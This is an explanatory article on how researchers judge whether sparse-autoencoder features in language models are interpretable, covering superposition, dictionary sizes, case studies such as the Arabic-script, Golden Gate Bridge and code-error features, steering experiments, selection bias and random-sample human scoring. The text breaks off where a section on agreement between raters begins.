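# Evaluating interpretability when a model has millions of features

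## Features, dictionaries and why people cannot read them all

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to explain what a trained neural network does by looking at its internal parts. With language models, the networks behind chatbots such as Claude and ChatGPT, they often split the model's internal activity into *features*. A feature is a direction in that activity that ideally stands for one concept, such as the Golden Gate Bridge or text in Arabic script. The largest published sets hold tens of millions of features, more than any team can read, so researchers who report that features are understandable are generalising from a few features studied in depth, a random sample, scores from another language model, or experiments on the output.

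### From neurons to features

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. At every layer, the model turns each token into a long list of numbers, and it predicts the next token from the list at the final layer. Researchers can record all these numbers exactly, but people cannot tell what a list of several thousand numbers means by looking at it.

Some of the numbers belong to *neurons*, the network's built-in units. A neuron adds up its inputs with learned weights, and the result, its *activation*, measures how strongly it responds to the token. Some neurons roughly stand for one concept, but many respond to several unrelated ones. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023), a paper from the AI company Anthropic, describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean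 text. In the image classifier Inception v1, one neuron responds to both the faces of cats and the fronts of cars. Researchers call such neurons *polysemantic*. When one is active, an observer can't tell from its activation alone which of its concepts is present.

The usual explanation is the *superposition hypothesis*, which holds that a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept its own combination of neurons, or direction in the space of activations. A space with 500 dimensions has room for only 500 directions at exact right angles to each other, but for far more that are nearly at right angles. Concepts in nearly perpendicular directions interfere with each other slightly, but the interference stays tolerable as long as few concepts are present at once. Ordinary text meets this condition because most concepts are absent from any given passage. For example,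 a passage in Korean is seldom also an HTTP request.

One way out would be to train models that have no superposition in the first place. Bricken and colleagues tried this and gave it up, and a toy calculation of theirs shows why. Take a model with a single neuron that is either on or off, and four equally common contexts, A to D, each followed by its own next token. The model's loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the correct token. If the neuron responds to A alone, the model is right whenever A occurs and otherwise guesses among three tokens, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, or about 0.82. If the neuron responds to both A and B, the model always guesses between two tokens, and the loss is ln 2, about 0.69. The polysemantic neuron wins, even though nothing here is in superposition. Ordinary training therefore rewards muddled neurons, and Bricken and colleagues turned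 to taking finished models apart instead. (Neurons still have their defenders, among them *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026), whose subtitle calls many learned features "neurons in disguise".)

### The sparse autoencoder

To find the directions, researchers train a second, much simpler network, called a *sparse autoencoder*, on recorded activations of the first. The autoencoder rebuilds each list of activations by combining a small number of features from a large set, called the *dictionary*. Bricken and colleagues used this method in 2023, as did a parallel paper, *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023).

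The first half of the network, the encoder, computes how active each feature is:

$$f_i(\mathbf{x}) = \mathrm{ReLU}(\mathbf{w}_i \cdot \mathbf{x} + b_i)$$

Here $\mathbf{x}$ is the list of $D$ activations that the language model produced for one token. The list $\mathbf{w}_i$ contains $D$ learned weights for feature $i$, and $b_i$ is a learned constant. ReLU replaces any negative value with zero. The result, $f_i(\mathbf{x})$, is the activation of feature $i$ on that token.

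The second half, the decoder, adds the active features back together:

$$\hat{\mathbf{x}} = \mathbf{c} + \sum_{i=1}^{F} f_i(\mathbf{x})\,\mathbf{d}_i$$

$F$ is the number of features in the dictionary, normally much larger than $D$. Each $\mathbf{d}_i$ is the direction of a feature, a list of $D$ numbers with length 1, and $\mathbf{c}$ is a learned constant list. The result $\hat{\mathbf{x}}$ is the reconstruction. Training adjusts all the weights to make the following loss small, on average over billions of tokens:

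$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert \mathbf{x} - \hat{\mathbf{x}} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_{i=1}^{F} f_i(\mathbf{x})$$

The first term is the squared error of the reconstruction. The second penalizes feature activity, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. Without the penalty, the autoencoder could use thousands of features for every token, and a person would learn little from any of them.

A small example shows the effect of the penalty on feature activations. Let $D = 2$ and $F = 3$, with directions $\mathbf{d}_1 = (1, 0)$, $\mathbf{d}_2 = (0, 1)$ and $\mathbf{d}_3 = (0.6, 0.8)$. The constants are zero, $\lambda$ is 0.1, and the encoder weights are $\mathbf{w}_1 = (1, -1)$, $\mathbf{w}_2 = (-2, 1)$ and $\mathbf{w}_3 = (0.6, 0.8)$. For a token with activations $\mathbf{x} = (3, 4)$, feature 1 gets 3 − 4 = −1 and feature 2 gets −6 + 4 = −2, both of which ReLU turns into 0. Feature 3 gets 1.8 +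 3.2 = 5. The reconstruction is 5 × (0.6, 0.8) = (3, 4), which is exact, so the loss is 0.1 × 5 = 0.5. A different encoder could also reconstruct $\mathbf{x}$ exactly from features 1 and 2, with feature activations 3 and 4, but its loss would be 0.1 × 7 = 0.7, so training favours the encoder that uses only feature 3.

The sparsity penalty also shrinks activations. In the example, lowering feature 3 from 5 to 4.95 makes the reconstruction slightly worse but still reduces the total loss, to 0.4975. This shrinkage is one reason why Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, from OpenAI, drop the penalty and keep only the *k* largest activations for each token. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025), in *Gemma Scope 2*, prefer a design that sets an activation to zero unless it passes a learned threshold, and that penalizes the number of active features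 rather than the sum of their activations.

In all these versions, the loss contains no term for whether a feature makes sense to a person. An autoencoder can reach a low loss with features that nobody understands, so researchers have to check separately whether they mean anything.

### How large the dictionaries became

In 2023 Bricken and colleagues trained dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 features on a language model with one layer and 512 neurons. They closely studied a dictionary with 4,096 features. Of those features, 168 were *dead*, meaning that they were active on none of 100 million sample texts, and another 292 were active on fewer than one in a million.

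Eight months later, *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024), also from Anthropic, presented three dictionaries for Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model at the time. The dictionaries had 1,048,576, 4,194,304 and 33,554,432 features. Fewer than 300 features were active on an average token. The share of dead features rose with dictionary size, from about 2% in the smallest to 35% in the middle one and 65% in the largest.

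Once a feature's activation is zero on every token, the feature is dead. It has almost no influence on the loss, so training can do almost nothing to correct it. Bricken and colleagues revived dead features by resetting their weights towards activations that the autoencoder reconstructed poorly. Gao and colleagues initialized the encoder as the transpose of the decoder and trained the dead features to model the remaining reconstruction error. With these measures, only 7% of the features were dead in their dictionary of 16 million for OpenAI's GPT-4. That leaves about 15 million live features, compared with fewer than 12 million in the Claude dictionary, which is twice the size.

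Whether a feature counts as dead depends on the sample. Templeton and colleagues and Gao and colleagues both looked at 10 million tokens, so a feature for something that appears once in 50 million tokens would most likely count as dead, even if it worked well. A low count of dead features shows only that most of the dictionary is in use. The review *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) points out that further evaluation is needed to tell whether the live features correspond to anything in the model.

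Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4 are proprietary, so outside researchers mostly work on open models with smaller public dictionaries. Google DeepMind (2025) described Gemma Scope 2 as the largest open-source release of interpretability tools by an AI lab. For each of five Gemma 3 models, it provides dictionaries of about 16,000 and 256,000 features at every layer, and of about 1 million at four selected layers. *Qwen-Scope* (2026) added dictionaries of 32,000 to 128,000 features for seven Qwen models. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reaches the millions by adding up features across layers; for the smallest model, each dictionary has 16,000 or 65,000. *Planning or Improvisation?* (2026) uses a public set for Gemma, labelled 2.5M, whose features are also spread over many layers. It consists of cross-layer transcoders, which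 are related to autoencoders and imitate the computation of many layers together.

### The reading time

If a person spent one minute on each feature and worked 2,000 hours a year, they would need about 280 years to read all 33,554,432 features in the largest Claude dictionary. Skipping the dead features would reduce this to about 98 years.

| Dictionary | Features | Dead | Working years, all features | Working years, live features |
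|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-layer model (Bricken and colleagues) | 4,096 | 4% | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet, small (Templeton and colleagues) | 1,048,576 | 2% | 8.7 | 8.6 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet, medium | 4,194,304 | 35% | 35 | 23 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet, large | 33,554,432 | 65% | 280 | 98 |
| GPT-4 (Gao and colleagues) | 16 million | 7% | 133 | 124 |

One person could get through the 2023 dictionary in under two weeks. A team of fifty could in principle read the live features in the largest one in two years, but the model would be long out of date by then. A minute per feature is too short to judge it properly, because a reader has to look at texts where the feature is weakly active as well as strongly active, and then at its effect on the output. Bricken and colleagues found this scoring so laborious that they did it only for a small sample. The Claude dictionaries also cover a single point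 in the model, halfway through its layers, so other layers would need their own dictionaries.

Bricken and colleagues suggest that a small dictionary might serve as a summary of a larger one, because features tend to split as the dictionary grows. Their dictionary of 512 features had one feature for base64, a way of writing binary data as text. The one with 4,096 had three, and the one with 16,384 had many more. But Templeton and colleagues found that the rarer a concept is, the larger the dictionary has to be before that concept gets its own feature, so someone who read only the small dictionary would miss mostly rare concepts.

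Language models read faster than people, and much of the evidence since 2023 comes from using them to describe and score features. Even with language models, a complete check was expensive at first. The most direct check would replace every activation in a layer with a value that a language model predicts from the feature's description. Bricken and colleagues estimated that this would cost $12,500 to $25,000 at 2023 prices for 100,000 features and a single text of 4,096 tokens.

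### What "interpretable" can mean

If researchers can check only part of a dictionary, it matters what they check for. But McDougall and colleagues wrote in 2025 that the field still had no consensus on how to reliably measure the quality of an autoencoder or its features. One difficulty is that the word "interpretable" covers four different claims.

A feature is *specific* if the concept in its description is usually present when the feature is active, and *sensitive* if the feature is usually active when the concept is present. A feature can easily have one property without the other. For example, a sample of a million tokens might contain 2,000 Portuguese tokens, and a feature described as "Portuguese text" might be active on 500 tokens, 490 of them Portuguese. Its specificity is 490 out of 500, or 98%, but its sensitivity is 490 out of 2,000, or about 25%. Someone who reads only the texts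 on which the feature is active will think it is close to perfect, even though it misses about three quarters of the Portuguese tokens.

Low sensitivity can also result from a description that is too broad. Gao and colleagues cite a feature that is active at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop", with a description that fits every "stop". The description holds whenever the feature is active, so specificity is high, but the feature is inactive on most occurrences of "stop", so sensitivity is low. (Gao and colleagues treat the description as a prediction of the feature, so their "recall" corresponds to specificity here and their "precision" to sensitivity.) Researchers have generally paid more attention to specificity. Bricken and colleagues considered it more important than sensitivity for ruling out polysemanticity. In their close studies of single features, Templeton and colleagues set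 out to establish specificity and effects on behaviour, but not sensitivity.

The third claim is that changing the feature's activation changes the model's output in a way that fits the description. This doesn't follow from the first two claims, because an autoencoder learns from activations alone and could learn a pattern in the text that the rest of the model doesn't use. Effects are a good test because the autoencoder isn't trained on them, so a match between what activates a feature and what the feature does is hard to attribute to the training method.

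The fourth claim is that the dictionary's features together account for most of what the model does. Researchers usually test this *coverage* by replacing the real activations with the reconstruction and measuring how much worse the model predicts text. A dictionary in which every feature is clear may still leave out half of what matters. Perfect reconstruction is also possible without explaining anything. Gao and colleagues give the extreme case of an autoencoder with unlimited features, only one of them active at a time, which could assign a separate feature to every possible list of activations.

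Bricken and colleagues used four lines of evidence to argue that features are easier to interpret than neurons. First, they studied a few chosen features in detail. For each one, they wrote a simple statistical test for the concept, such as a score for Arabic characters, and compared it with the feature's activations and effects. Second, a person scored how well a single explanation fitted the activations and effects of each feature or neuron in a random sample, without knowing which was which. Third, a language model described each feature from example texts, then predicted the feature's activations on new text from that description alone. Fourth, another automated test used the same descriptions to predict *logit weights*, the amounts by which a feature directly raises or lowers the model's score for each possible next token. All four assess features one at a time, so Bricken and colleagues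 had to estimate separately, from the model's loss, how much of the model the features cover.

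## Case studies of chosen features

Bricken and colleagues began with features for Arabic script, DNA sequences, base64 and Hebrew, which they chose because they are easy to check. They acknowledge that these four are cherry-picked. For each feature, they tried to show that it is specific and sensitive, that it affects the output in a way that fits its interpretation, that it doesn't correspond to a single neuron, and that a second model has a matching feature. They examined the Arabic feature most thoroughly.

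### Arabic script from start to finish

To count how often the feature is right, someone has to label millions of tokens as Arabic or not Arabic without looking at the feature. Bricken and colleagues did this with their score for Arabic characters, a computable stand-in for the concept:

$$\text{score}(s) = \log \frac{P(s \mid \text{Arabic})}{P(s)}$$

Here $P(s \mid \text{Arabic})$ is the probability of the string $s$ in Arabic-script text, and $P(s)$ is its probability in the training data as a whole. A positive score means that $s$ is more typical of Arabic script than of text in general. By Bayes' rule, the score also equals

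$$\log \frac{P(\text{Arabic} \mid s)}{P(\text{Arabic})}$$

This version is easy to compute because Arabic script has its own blocks in Unicode, the standard numbering of characters. Bricken and colleagues set $P(\text{Arabic} \mid s)$ to 1 if every character of $s$ comes from those blocks, and to $10^{-10}$ otherwise. If $P(\text{Arabic})$ is 0.0013, a purely Arabic string scores ln(1/0.0013), or about 6.6, and a string with one Latin letter scores about −16. The tokenizer often splits an Arabic letter into two tokens. For these partial characters, Bricken and colleagues sampled occurrences in the data and used the share that came from Arabic script. Since a feature may respond to earlier text, they also scored several stretches of text ending at each token and kept the highest score.

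They used a logarithm because, in this one-layer model, a feature adds to the scores of the next tokens in proportion to its activation, and those scores work like log-probabilities. Training should therefore push the activation to track a log-likelihood.

Arabic script makes up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the feature is active, more than 600 times its share of the training data. That 81% is an average over all activation strengths. The Arabic share rises from 25% when the feature is barely active to 98% when its activation is above 5.

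The feature's sensitivity is weaker than its specificity. In a random sample of Arabic text, it missed five instances of the prefix "al-", the Arabic "the". A different Arabic feature was active in exactly those places. When a letter spans two tokens, the feature is usually active only on the second, and another feature is active on the first. Over 40 million tokens, the feature's activation had a correlation of 0.74 with the stand-in score, cut off at zero. Misses and false alarms both lower the correlation, so it measures sensitivity and specificity together.

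Bricken and colleagues then tested the feature's effect on the output. They ran passages through the model with the feature set to zero at every token and recorded how the predictions changed. Without the feature, the model predicted Arabic tokens less well, both where the feature had been strongly active and where it had been about half as active. The only tokens that the feature had made less likely were punctuation marks that Arabic shares with other scripts. They also gave the model the numbers from 1 to 10, separated by commas, and held the feature at the highest value they had observed. The model continued with text that matched the feature's interpretation instead of the next number.

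A researcher who examined the model one neuron at a time would have missed the Arabic feature. Only one of the 512 neurons had any Arabic in its 20 strongest examples, and 18 of that neuron's examples were in English, one was in Cyrillic and one was in Arabic. The neuron whose activation correlated best with the feature responds to a mixture of non-English languages. The feature draws on many neurons, 27 of them with weights of magnitude 0.1 or more, and the three largest of these weights are negative.

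Finally, they trained a second model on the same data from a different random start, trained a dictionary on that model, and looked for the feature with the most similar activations. The best match had a correlation of 0.91 with the original and was, if anything, a little cleaner at low activations. The logit weights of the two features correlated at only 0.23, because most of a feature's logit weights are small noise, but both features clearly raise the logits of Arabic tokens. This rules out a fluke of one training run, but not a quirk of the data or the method, which both models shared.

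### When the stand-in is the problem

The same examination of the other three features gave more uneven numbers.

| Feature | Correlation with stand-in | Correlation with best match in second model | Likely reasons for disagreement with the stand-in |
|---|---|---|---|
| DNA | 0.80 | 0.92 | Stand-in misses DNA written with spaces or punctuation |
| Arabic script | 0.74 | 0.91 | Other features cover "al-" and the first parts of split letters |
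| Hebrew | 0.55 | 0.92 | Another feature covers the first parts of split letters |
| base64 | 0.38 | 0.85 | Stand-in accepts other codes; other features cover part of base64 |

For DNA, the stand-in treats a sequence as a random string of A, T, C and G, each with probability ¼. This gives "CAT" a probability of 1/64 as DNA, far higher than its frequency in ordinary text, so the stand-in would mistake the word for DNA in a sentence about pets. Bricken and colleagues therefore scored at least two tokens at a time. In all but two of the sampled cases where the feature and the stand-in disagreed, the feature was active on real DNA that the stand-in had missed. In "TGG AGT", for instance, the space makes the stand-in fail. The feature is also active on the punctuation in "5'-TCT", just before the sequence starts, and turning it off there makes the model worse at predicting the letters that follow.

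For base64, the stand-in is instead too broad. It gives each of the 64 permitted characters a probability of 1/64, so a string scores high whenever it is more likely as random base64 than as ordinary text. Hexadecimal strings, which use only digits and the letters A to F, score high because they are so unlikely as ordinary text. But the model's dictionary has a separate feature for hexadecimal, and the base64 feature does not respond to those strings. Bricken and colleagues attribute most of the low correlation to this mismatch. The match of 0.85 in the second model supports their explanation, since a feature that responded more or less at random would be unlikely to reappear there.

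Of the dictionary's three base64 features, one responds more to letters and another more to digits. The tokenizer explains this split because it merges neighbouring digits into one token. If a token in a base64 string is a single digit, the next token can't start with a digit, so the digit feature gives digits much less support as the next token. The third feature seemed to follow no rule, but a clue came from a token it responds to particularly strongly, "ICAgICAg", which is base64 for six spaces. The feature's strongest examples all contained stretches that decode into readable text, while none of the strongest examples for the other two did.

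That last comparison matters because a patient reader can find some rule for almost any set of examples. Here the rule also separated the third feature from its neighbours. But this case is a problem for quick scoring, because a reader with only a minute would have labelled the feature as noise.

### Abstract concepts in Claude 3 Sonnet

Stand-ins only work for concepts that a few lines of code can recognise. Bricken and colleagues already had no good formula for text about fantasy games, and a larger model has many more features of that kind. Templeton and colleagues therefore replaced the formula with a judge. They gave Claude 3 Opus, then Anthropic's largest model, a proposed description and texts on which the feature was active, and asked it to rate each text:

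- 0: the feature is irrelevant to the whole text.
- 1: it is related to the text, but only vaguely, or not near the marked words.
- 2: it is loosely related to the marked words, or related to something close by.
- 3: it cleanly identifies the marked words.

*Scaling Monosemanticity* reports ratings of how well texts fit a feature's description, using roughly 1,000 activations for each of four features: the Golden Gate Bridge, brain sciences, popular tourist attractions, and transit infrastructure. The researchers also checked some of the ratings by hand. All the texts with strong activations fitted the descriptions well, and the ratings fell as activations got weaker. For example, the bridge feature responds weakly to other San Francisco landmarks and to similar bridges, and the transit feature responds weakly to instructions about which through-hole to use for a mechanical part.

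A model's judgement of what counts as "loosely related" is harder to inspect than the Arabic formula, which is crude but lets anyone see where it goes wrong, as with "TGG AGT". The rubric also leaves out sensitivity, which Templeton and colleagues considered hard to measure without an unbiased way to produce text about a concept. They did a spot check instead, using the first sentence of Wikipedia's article on the bridge in several languages, including Chinese, Japanese, Korean, Russian, Vietnamese and Greek, with any English in parentheses removed. In every language, the bridge feature had the highest average activation of all features. That is impressive for one famous landmark, but it doesn't carry over to other features. *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (2025) reports eight features with automated scores above 0.9 and a sensitivity of zero, though for three of them the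 test texts may be at fault.

In the better-known steering experiments, Templeton and colleagues held the bridge feature at ten times its highest observed value, and Claude started to describe itself as the Golden Gate Bridge. When they held the transit feature at five times its maximum, Claude mentioned a bridge where it otherwise wouldn't have. They had based their descriptions of the features on texts where the features were active, but they intervened in conversations where the features were inactive, so the effects tested the descriptions in a new way.

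### The code-error feature

The most persuasive of these studies is of a feature for mistakes in computer code, because Templeton and colleagues tested and ruled out narrower explanations. They first noticed the feature on a short Python function that adds two numbers, *left* and *right*, with the second misspelled as "rihgt". The feature activated at the misspelling and stayed active almost continuously afterwards.

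The feature was active on the same bug in Python, C and Scheme, so it was not specific to one language, even though C and Scheme look quite different. It was inactive when the researchers put "turn rihgt" into a request for walking directions, which suggests that it did not detect misspellings in general. It also responded to more than misspellings in code, since it was active on a division by zero and on a function call to print a message −1 times. Python runs that call without an error and prints nothing, so the feature's concept seems to include input that makes no sense as well as outright errors. In the training texts, the researchers found the feature active on array overflows, writes to a null pointer and assertions that 1 equals 2.

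They then changed its activation:

- On correct code, with the feature at three times its maximum, the model invented an error message.
- On the buggy code, with the feature at minus five times its maximum, the model ignored the bug and gave the output of the correct function.
- With an extra prompt symbol at the end, inviting a new line of code, the same negative setting made the model rewrite the function without the misspelling.

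Templeton and colleagues warn that the rewriting depends on details of the prompt. They also suspect that the error feature they found is one of many that represent different kinds of errors.

Another code feature responds to addition. It is active on the name of a function that adds its inputs, but not when the same name belongs to a function that multiplies them. It is also active on the name of a function that only calls another function to do the adding. With the feature forced to five times its maximum on a function that multiplies 1 by 2, Claude answered 3 and explained that the function returns the sum. No list of words could reproduce this behaviour, because the name alone doesn't determine what the function does. Anyone who claims that sparse autoencoders merely find words therefore has to explain both of these features.

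### Are the weak activations a problem?

AIZI (June 2024) argued in *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* that naming the bridge feature after its strongest examples gives a false sense of security. The chart of ratings shows that most of the feature's activations are weak and that most weak activations get the lowest rating. Judging the chart by eye, he estimated that under 10% of the activations are strong enough for the name "the Golden Gate Bridge feature" to fit. By Opus's rating, the median text on which the feature is active has nothing to do with the bridge.

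AIZI also thought the presentation hides this. The published examples come from evenly spaced intervals between zero and the maximum activation, so rare strong activations get as much space as common weak ones. The steering experiments used ten times the maximum rather than, say, a tenth of it.

Templeton and colleagues had already listed several possible causes of the low ratings. Weak activations might represent low confidence or a loose association. The autoencoder might separate features imperfectly, features that aren't quite perpendicular might interfere with each other, or the description might be slightly off. They weren't too worried, because the strongest activations have the most influence on the output. They had also found that setting small activations to zero can improve specificity without making the reconstruction much worse. A comment under AIZI's post argued that one should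 weight each activation by its size before counting, because removing weak activations damages the model's predictions less than removing strong ones.

Both sides can be right about the same feature. If a feature is active with strength 1 on 900 unrelated tokens and strength 10 on 100 tokens about the bridge, the bridge accounts for 10% of its activations by count but 53% (1,000 out of 1,900) when they are weighted by strength. Which number matters depends on how the feature is used. A researcher steering the model sets the feature's strength and can keep it high. But AIZI gives the example of an alarm that shuts the model down whenever the code-error feature is active. It would go off constantly on harmless text, and raising the threshold would let some real errors through.

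Later work confirms that the pattern is common. *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* (2025) found that accuracy drops from a feature's strongest examples to its weakest, and drops least for the features with the highest overall accuracy. Quirke, Shabalin and Belrose (2025), in *Binary Sparse Coding for Interpretability*, describe a feature in a small open model that activates only on documentation inside Python code when its activation is in the top 70% of its range, but in many different contexts when its activation is lower.

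Quirke and colleagues also tried to eliminate weak activations by training dictionaries in which every activation is either 0 or 1. The average feature became easier to interpret, but reconstruction got worse, and some new features were active very often with no discernible meaning. One was active on more than half of all tokens, whereas no feature in the ordinary dictionary was active on more than 10%. When they weighted features by how often they were active, the ordinary dictionaries were slightly more interpretable. They suspect that the information in the weak activations moved into these frequently active features. If so, weak activations aren't just noise that a better design could remove.

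### Finding a feature among millions

All these studies start with a feature that someone has already found. To find features, Templeton and colleagues mostly gave the model a short text and looked at which features had the highest activations on a particular token. On "Bridge" in "The Golden Gate Bridge", the top five features were for the bridge itself, the word "bridge" in several languages, words in phrases containing "Golden Gate", "Bridge" in the names of particular bridges, and the names of landmarks such as Machu Picchu. Automatically written descriptions of the features made such lists quick to read.

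A single prompt often activates features for punctuation or syntax. To remove them, Templeton and colleagues used several prompts on the same subject and kept only features active on all of them and inactive on a contrasting set. For a photograph of the bridge, they removed every feature that was also active on a picture of Taylor Swift. For unsafe code, they trained a simple classifier on secure and vulnerable programs and used it to find the features that distinguished the two.

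They also searched for features near ones they had already found, because features with similar directions tend to have related meanings. Features for Alcatraz and the Presidio are close to the bridge feature. Those for Lake Tahoe and Yosemite are further away, and those for tourist regions elsewhere, such as the Isle of Skye, are further still.

Neither method reliably finds the features that matter for a particular answer. For that, Templeton and colleagues used *attribution*, a quick estimate of how much a feature contributes to the choice between two next tokens. They gave Claude the sentence "The capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball is" and compared the right answer, Sacramento, with Albany:

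$$a_i = f_i(\mathbf{x})\;\mathbf{d}_i \cdot \nabla_{\mathbf{x}}\left(\ell_{\text{Sacramento}} - \ell_{\text{Albany}}\right)$$

Here $\ell$ is the model's score for a token, and the gradient $\nabla_{\mathbf{x}}$ gives how much the difference between the two scores changes when each number in $\mathbf{x}$ changes slightly. Its dot product with the direction $\mathbf{d}_i$ gives the effect of one unit of the feature, and multiplying that by the activation gives the feature's estimated total effect. One backward pass gives the gradient for all features, whereas ablation needs a separate run for each feature at each position.

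The five features with the largest ablation effects were for Kobe Bryant, California, capitals, Los Angeles and the Lakers, which looks like the chain of reasoning that the question requires. Ranking features by activation would have placed some of these far down the list, with the Lakers feature 70th and the California feature 97th. The ten features with the largest ablation effects included eight of the ten with the highest attribution, but only three of the ten most active. Templeton and colleagues describe the example as somewhat cherry-picked, and on some other prompts the method found only features tied to the input or the output, with none for intermediate steps.

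These searches all start from something the researcher already has in mind. Marcílio-Jr and Eler (2026), in *Navigating the Concept Space of Language Models*, built a browsing tool, Concept Explorer, for people who don't know what they are looking for. A language model writes a short description of each feature from the 16 texts that activate it most, and the tool arranges the descriptions on a map with several levels of detail. On 36,864 features of a small model, the map showed a large region for punctuation that contained a rare feature for dashes and list markers. The map can't be more accurate than the descriptions, and because these are based on the strongest examples, it leaves out weak activations.

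Researchers who compare models can instead rank features by how much their activation changed. *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026), a study of models deliberately trained to have quirks, ranks features both by activation and by the increase in activation over the original model, and keeps the top 150 from each list.

### What selection does to the evidence

Every search method guarantees some of the evidence for the features it finds. A feature found by its activity on "Golden Gate Bridge" will be active on that phrase, and one chosen by attribution will probably have some effect on the answer. Only tests that played no part in the selection add evidence. For the bridge feature, these include the Greek and Korean sentences and the steering results. For the code-error feature, the strongest evidence is that it was inactive on a misspelling in ordinary English, where it could easily have been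 active.

*Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (2026) tests a method that several earlier studies had used to find "reasoning features". Those studies compared texts that contain step-by-step reasoning with texts that don't, and picked the features with the largest difference in activation. But the two kinds of text also differ in vocabulary, so a feature picked this way may respond to particular words rather than to reasoning. When the new study inserted a few words associated with each feature into text without any reasoning, many of the features became active. This result held across 22 configurations.

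Larger dictionaries produce more false discoveries. A researcher who checks a million features against a concept, with a test that wrongly passes 5% of unrelated ones, will get about 50,000 false discoveries. *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (2025) addresses this with model-X knockoffs, a statistical technique that adds artificial copies of the features with no link of their own to the concept. It uses the number of copies that pass the test to estimate how many real features passed by chance.

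Even a case study with no such flaw shows only that a feature of this kind exists. That was useful to know, since before 2024 nobody knew whether the method would work on a large commercial model. But it doesn't show what proportion of features are good. The largest Claude dictionary has about 12 million live features, so if only one in a thousand were clear, researchers would still have 12,000 to choose from. A hundred flawless case studies of features picked for their clarity would be as consistent with that rate as with a rate of 90%.

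## People scoring random samples of features

To estimate what share of a dictionary's features are interpretable, researchers have to judge a random sample, including the features that baffle them. Bricken and colleagues had a person score the sample because they had no metric they trusted more than human judgement.

### The 2023 study

The annotator was Adam Jermyn, one of the authors, who had also helped to write the scoring rubric. He did not know whether he was looking at a feature or a neuron. For each one, he formed an interpretation from sample texts and from the tokens that it makes more likely. He then rated five things:

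| What he rated | Points |
|---|---|
| His confidence in the interpretation | 0–3 |
| How well the strongly activating tokens fit it | 0–5 |
| How well the positive logit weights fit it | 0–3 |
| Whether any logit weights that don't fit differ clearly in size from those that do | 0–1 |
| How specific the interpretation is | 0–3 |

The points add up to 15, but the highest possible score is 14, because full marks for the logit weights leave no misfits to rate in the next row. A score of 12 could consist of full marks for confidence and tokens, plus 2 points each for logit weights and specificity. Specificity means narrowness, so "Arabic script" would score higher than "languages other than English". The rubric doesn't measure sensitivity, so a feature that stays inactive on half of all Arabic text could still score 14.

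Jermyn scored 412 activation intervals from 162 features and neurons. The median feature interval scored 12, while the median neuron scored 0, which means that he couldn't form a hypothesis about it. Bricken and colleagues considered features with scores above 8 quite interpretable, though they call this cutoff very subjective.

The blinding was probably imperfect. An author who expects neurons to be jumbled may assume that any jumbled set of texts comes from a neuron and give up on it early. Only one person scored the intervals, so we don't know how a second annotator would have scored them. Still, a strict or lenient annotator would have shifted the scores of both groups, and a gap of 12 points on a 14-point scale is hard to explain by personal judgment alone. The ranking seems reliable for this small model, though the conclusion about neurons in general has since become more contested.

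The points for logit weights were useful in a control, where Bricken and colleagues applied the rubric to features from a copy of the model with shuffled weights. Some of these features scored 0, like the neurons. The rest scored above 0 but below the real features, partly because features in a shuffled model have no sensible effect on the output. Someone who read only the texts might have accepted many of the shuffled model's features, although they reflect patterns in the data rather than anything the model learned.

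For Claude 3 Sonnet, Templeton and colleagues manually inspected a random sample of 50 features and 50 neurons. The neurons seemed much less interpretable and typically responded in several unrelated contexts. This was an overall impression, formed without a rubric. A language model did the scoring for their numerical comparison of 100 features and 100 neurons. They also checked whether the features merely duplicated neurons in earlier layers. For 82% of a random set of features, the most correlated neuron had a correlation of 0.3 or less, and when the researchers read the examples for these pairs, they found almost no resemblance in meaning.

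### What the strongest examples hide

Jermyn's samples came from the whole range of activation strengths. Bricken and colleagues insisted on this because many polysemantic neurons seem to represent one concept when a reader sees only their strongest examples. For example, a neuron might have 1,000 recorded activations: 50 on academic citations (strength 8 to 10), 300 on Korean text (4 to 6) and 650 on HTTP requests (1 to 3). Its 20 strongest examples would all be citations, so a reader who saw only those would call it a citation neuron, although 95% of its activations are on something else.

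To avoid this, they divided the range from zero to the maximum into 11 intervals of equal width, and Jermyn scored intervals separately against his overall interpretation. For the imaginary neuron, the top intervals would fit "citations" and the others would not. Equal intervals over-represent rare strong activations, the same drawback AIZI pointed out in the published examples for the bridge feature. The interpretations fitted the weaker intervals less well, so the typical activation would have scored lower than the typical interval.

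For a later study, *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose divided the activations into tenths instead, so that every activation had the same chance of selection. They looked at sets of five short texts. Four of the texts activated the same feature at similar strength, and the fifth, the intruder, did not activate it. Across 56 features from a small open model, they picked out the intruder 65% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. On the strongest tenth of activations they were right 78% of the time, so testing only the strongest examples would have overstated their accuracy by 13 points. They got more than 80% right on a third of the features and less than 30% on one in seven.

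Many human studies still test descriptions only on the inputs with the highest activations. According to *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025), perhaps the most common method is to show these inputs to paid online raters and ask whether the description fits. This measures only specificity at high activation. In *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations* (2025), Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues therefore had raters mark whether a concept was present in images from the full range, including images on which the neuron was inactive, and correlated the answers with the activations. They did this for 100 random neurons in each of two image classifiers, with descriptions from five methods. The best method, which was also the only one designed to describe the whole range of activation, reached an average correlation of only about 0.19. This figure is for neurons in vision models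 and doesn't carry over to features in language models, but the same test would work on those features.

### How far raters agree

If two careful people disagree about a feature, its score depends on which of them rates it. Bricken and colleagues used a single annotator, so they could not measure this disagreement, but three later studies report some figures on it.

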